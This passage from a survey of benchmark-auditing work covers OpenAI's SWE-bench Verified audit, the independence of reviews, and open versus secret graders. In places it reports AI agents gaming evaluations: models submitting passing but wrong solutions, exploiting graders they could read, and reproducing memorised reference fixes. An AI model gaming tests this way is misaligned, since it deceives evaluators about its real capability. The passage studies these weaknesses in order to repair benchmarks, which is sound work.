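Measured detection rates for such reviews depend heavily on what counts as a match. *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* tests reviewing agents on faults that benchmark authors later acknowledged. An agent using GPT-5.4 identified the right cause in 35% to 60% of cases. Counting every faulty task that an agent flagged, even for the wrong reason, overstated detection by up to 54 percentage points. The cause matters for repairs because fixing the wrong thing leaves the fault in place. Another system, *AgentSuite*, also looks for mismatches between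 the connected parts of a task.

### OpenAI's audit by software engineers

The best-known review of this kind relied mostly on people. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team checked every problem they flagged.

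They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4% of the 138 problems:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One imported a function by a name that the description never mentioned, so a correct solution with another name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description didn't ask for. One description covered a single bug, while the tests covered three.
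- The other 5.1% had various faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it picked because a strong model kept failing them. The roughly 82 faulty problems it found make up 16% of the benchmark's 500. Wang, Li and colleagues cite this audit as evidence of tests that accept wrong solutions, but it mainly found tests that reject correct ones. BenchJack's results show that the same benchmark has both weaknesses.

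Three experts had reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the selection in 2024. OpenAI has since recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but Rajan notes that the company later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken as well.

### What makes a review independent

To judge how much a review adds to the author's own checks, it helps to know who wrote the harness, whether the reviewer sees the expected answers, whether the reviewer shares a model with the author, who decides disputes, and whether the findings are public.

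| Review | Who wrote the harness | Does the reviewer see the answers? | Models used | Who decides disputes | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BenchJack | Other teams | Yes, if they are in the repository | Claude Code attacks and repairs | The benchmark's own score, for successful attacks | The program and the attacks |
| Auto Benchmark Audit | Other teams | Yes | Claude models | The researchers' reviewers, for a sample | The program and all findings |
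| BenchGuard | Other teams | Yes | Five models from three companies | The benchmark's authors for one benchmark, expert revisions for the other | The program and the confirmed faults |
| OpenAI | Others wrote SWE-bench, and OpenAI selected the 500 problems | Yes, the tests | None for judging the tests | A second team | Totals and examples |
| Rajan | Other teams | The failing tests and, in the main experiment, part of the reference fix | Claude models attack, write tests and judge | Test runs where possible, otherwise models | Results per task |

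Authors are poorly placed to notice their own unstated assumptions. Tu and colleagues call this "solution fixation", meaning that people who have one solution in mind stop seeing how else a reader could interpret the task. OpenAI was reviewing its own selection and reached an unfavorable result. But it also sells models whose scores the faulty tests had lowered, so it had reasons both to defend the selection and to find fault with it. BenchGuard's second test is less independent than it looks, because Phylo, the company where four of BenchGuard's six authors work, published the expert revisions. Tu and colleagues state, however, that the experts worked independently of the program.

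Seeing the answers helps a reviewer find contradictions between a task and its grader, but it can also bias the reviewer toward the stored answer. This risk applies to these five reviews and to the ELT-Bench audit.

When one model fills several roles, as in SplitBench's conversions, its blind spots can go unnoticed. BenchGuard's results suggest that this problem is substantial. At least one of its five models found 20 of the 24 problems, but a majority of three or more found only 11. A benchmark author who used a model to write the harness should therefore have a different model review it, and preferably several.

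Disputes are easiest to settle when the review produces something that anyone can run, such as BenchJack's score or Rajan's paired tests. There is no such test for whether "the 2010 season" is ambiguous, so people have to decide. The maintainers know the task best but may defend it, while the reviewers may defend their findings. The ScienceAgentBench team confirmed faults in its own work, which is more persuasive than confirmation from the BenchGuard team would have been.

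When a reviewer publishes findings, others can check and correct them. An early version of Rajan's study reported that 28.6% of the 49 tasks accepted wrong solutions and that a model had repaired nine of 11. After checking each claim by running the code, Rajan lowered the first figure to 22.4% and found that most of the claimed repairs did not work. OpenAI published totals and examples, which give outsiders less to check.

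### Open and secret graders

Publishing a grader lets outsiders find its faults, but agents and their developers can study it too. Researchers disagree about which effect matters more.

One argument for open benchmarks is that expert review often misses faults. ScienceAgentBench still had 12 confirmed faults after several rounds of validation, and SWE-bench Verified had about 82 after three experts had approved each problem. A private benchmark probably has similar faults, but only people with access can find them. BenchJack, Auto Benchmark Audit and BenchGuard all depend on access to published graders.

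Public benchmarks also get repaired. According to Rajan, maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 hours of engineering work repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Because the new version is also public, Rajan could test 100 of its tasks and show that 23 still accepted wrong solutions. Rajan also sent the maintainers of DeepSWE a new test for each of nine weak tasks.

OpenAI has the best evidence for keeping answers secret. It had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about SWE-bench Verified. For at least some tasks, each model could reproduce the reference fix or the exact wording of the task description. GPT-5 had the answers while it asked the questions, so another model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed them. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it recalled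 a setting from the software's release notes. The tests required that setting, but the task description didn't mention it.

This shows the harm of publishing solutions, which is a separate issue from publishing grading code. As for grading code, the attacker in SplitBench's test more often passed by exploiting weak tests when it could read the oracle. Rajan found only two weak tasks among 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1, and both attacks came from a model that had read the grader.

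The apparently larger effect in Rajan's main experiment on SWE-bench Verified overstates how much seeing the reference fix helps an agent that is free to submit any solution. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 saw part of the fix, it found a passing but wrong solution to 57.8% of tasks, compared with 32.0% when it didn't. Seeing the fix also showed the model which solution to avoid. When it didn't see the fix, 31% of its passing solutions were the reference fix itself, perhaps from memory.

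An author can publish the grading code and keep the test inputs and expected answers secret, as SplitBench allows. Outsiders could then check whether the grader accepts the agent's reports without verifying them or compares numbers as text. They couldn't find a wrong expected value, such as ELT-Bench's "most influential user", unless the author gave them access to the hidden data. Auditors could get that access under a confidentiality agreement, and the author could publish their findings in full once a task is retired.

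OpenAI recommends protecting published benchmark data with passwords and asks for more tasks that experts write privately. A password mainly keeps the data out of web crawls, through which much of it enters training data. It has no effect on copies that are already public, and private tasks are expensive to write and review. For an existing public benchmark, the author can therefore only correct the tasks in the open or replace them.
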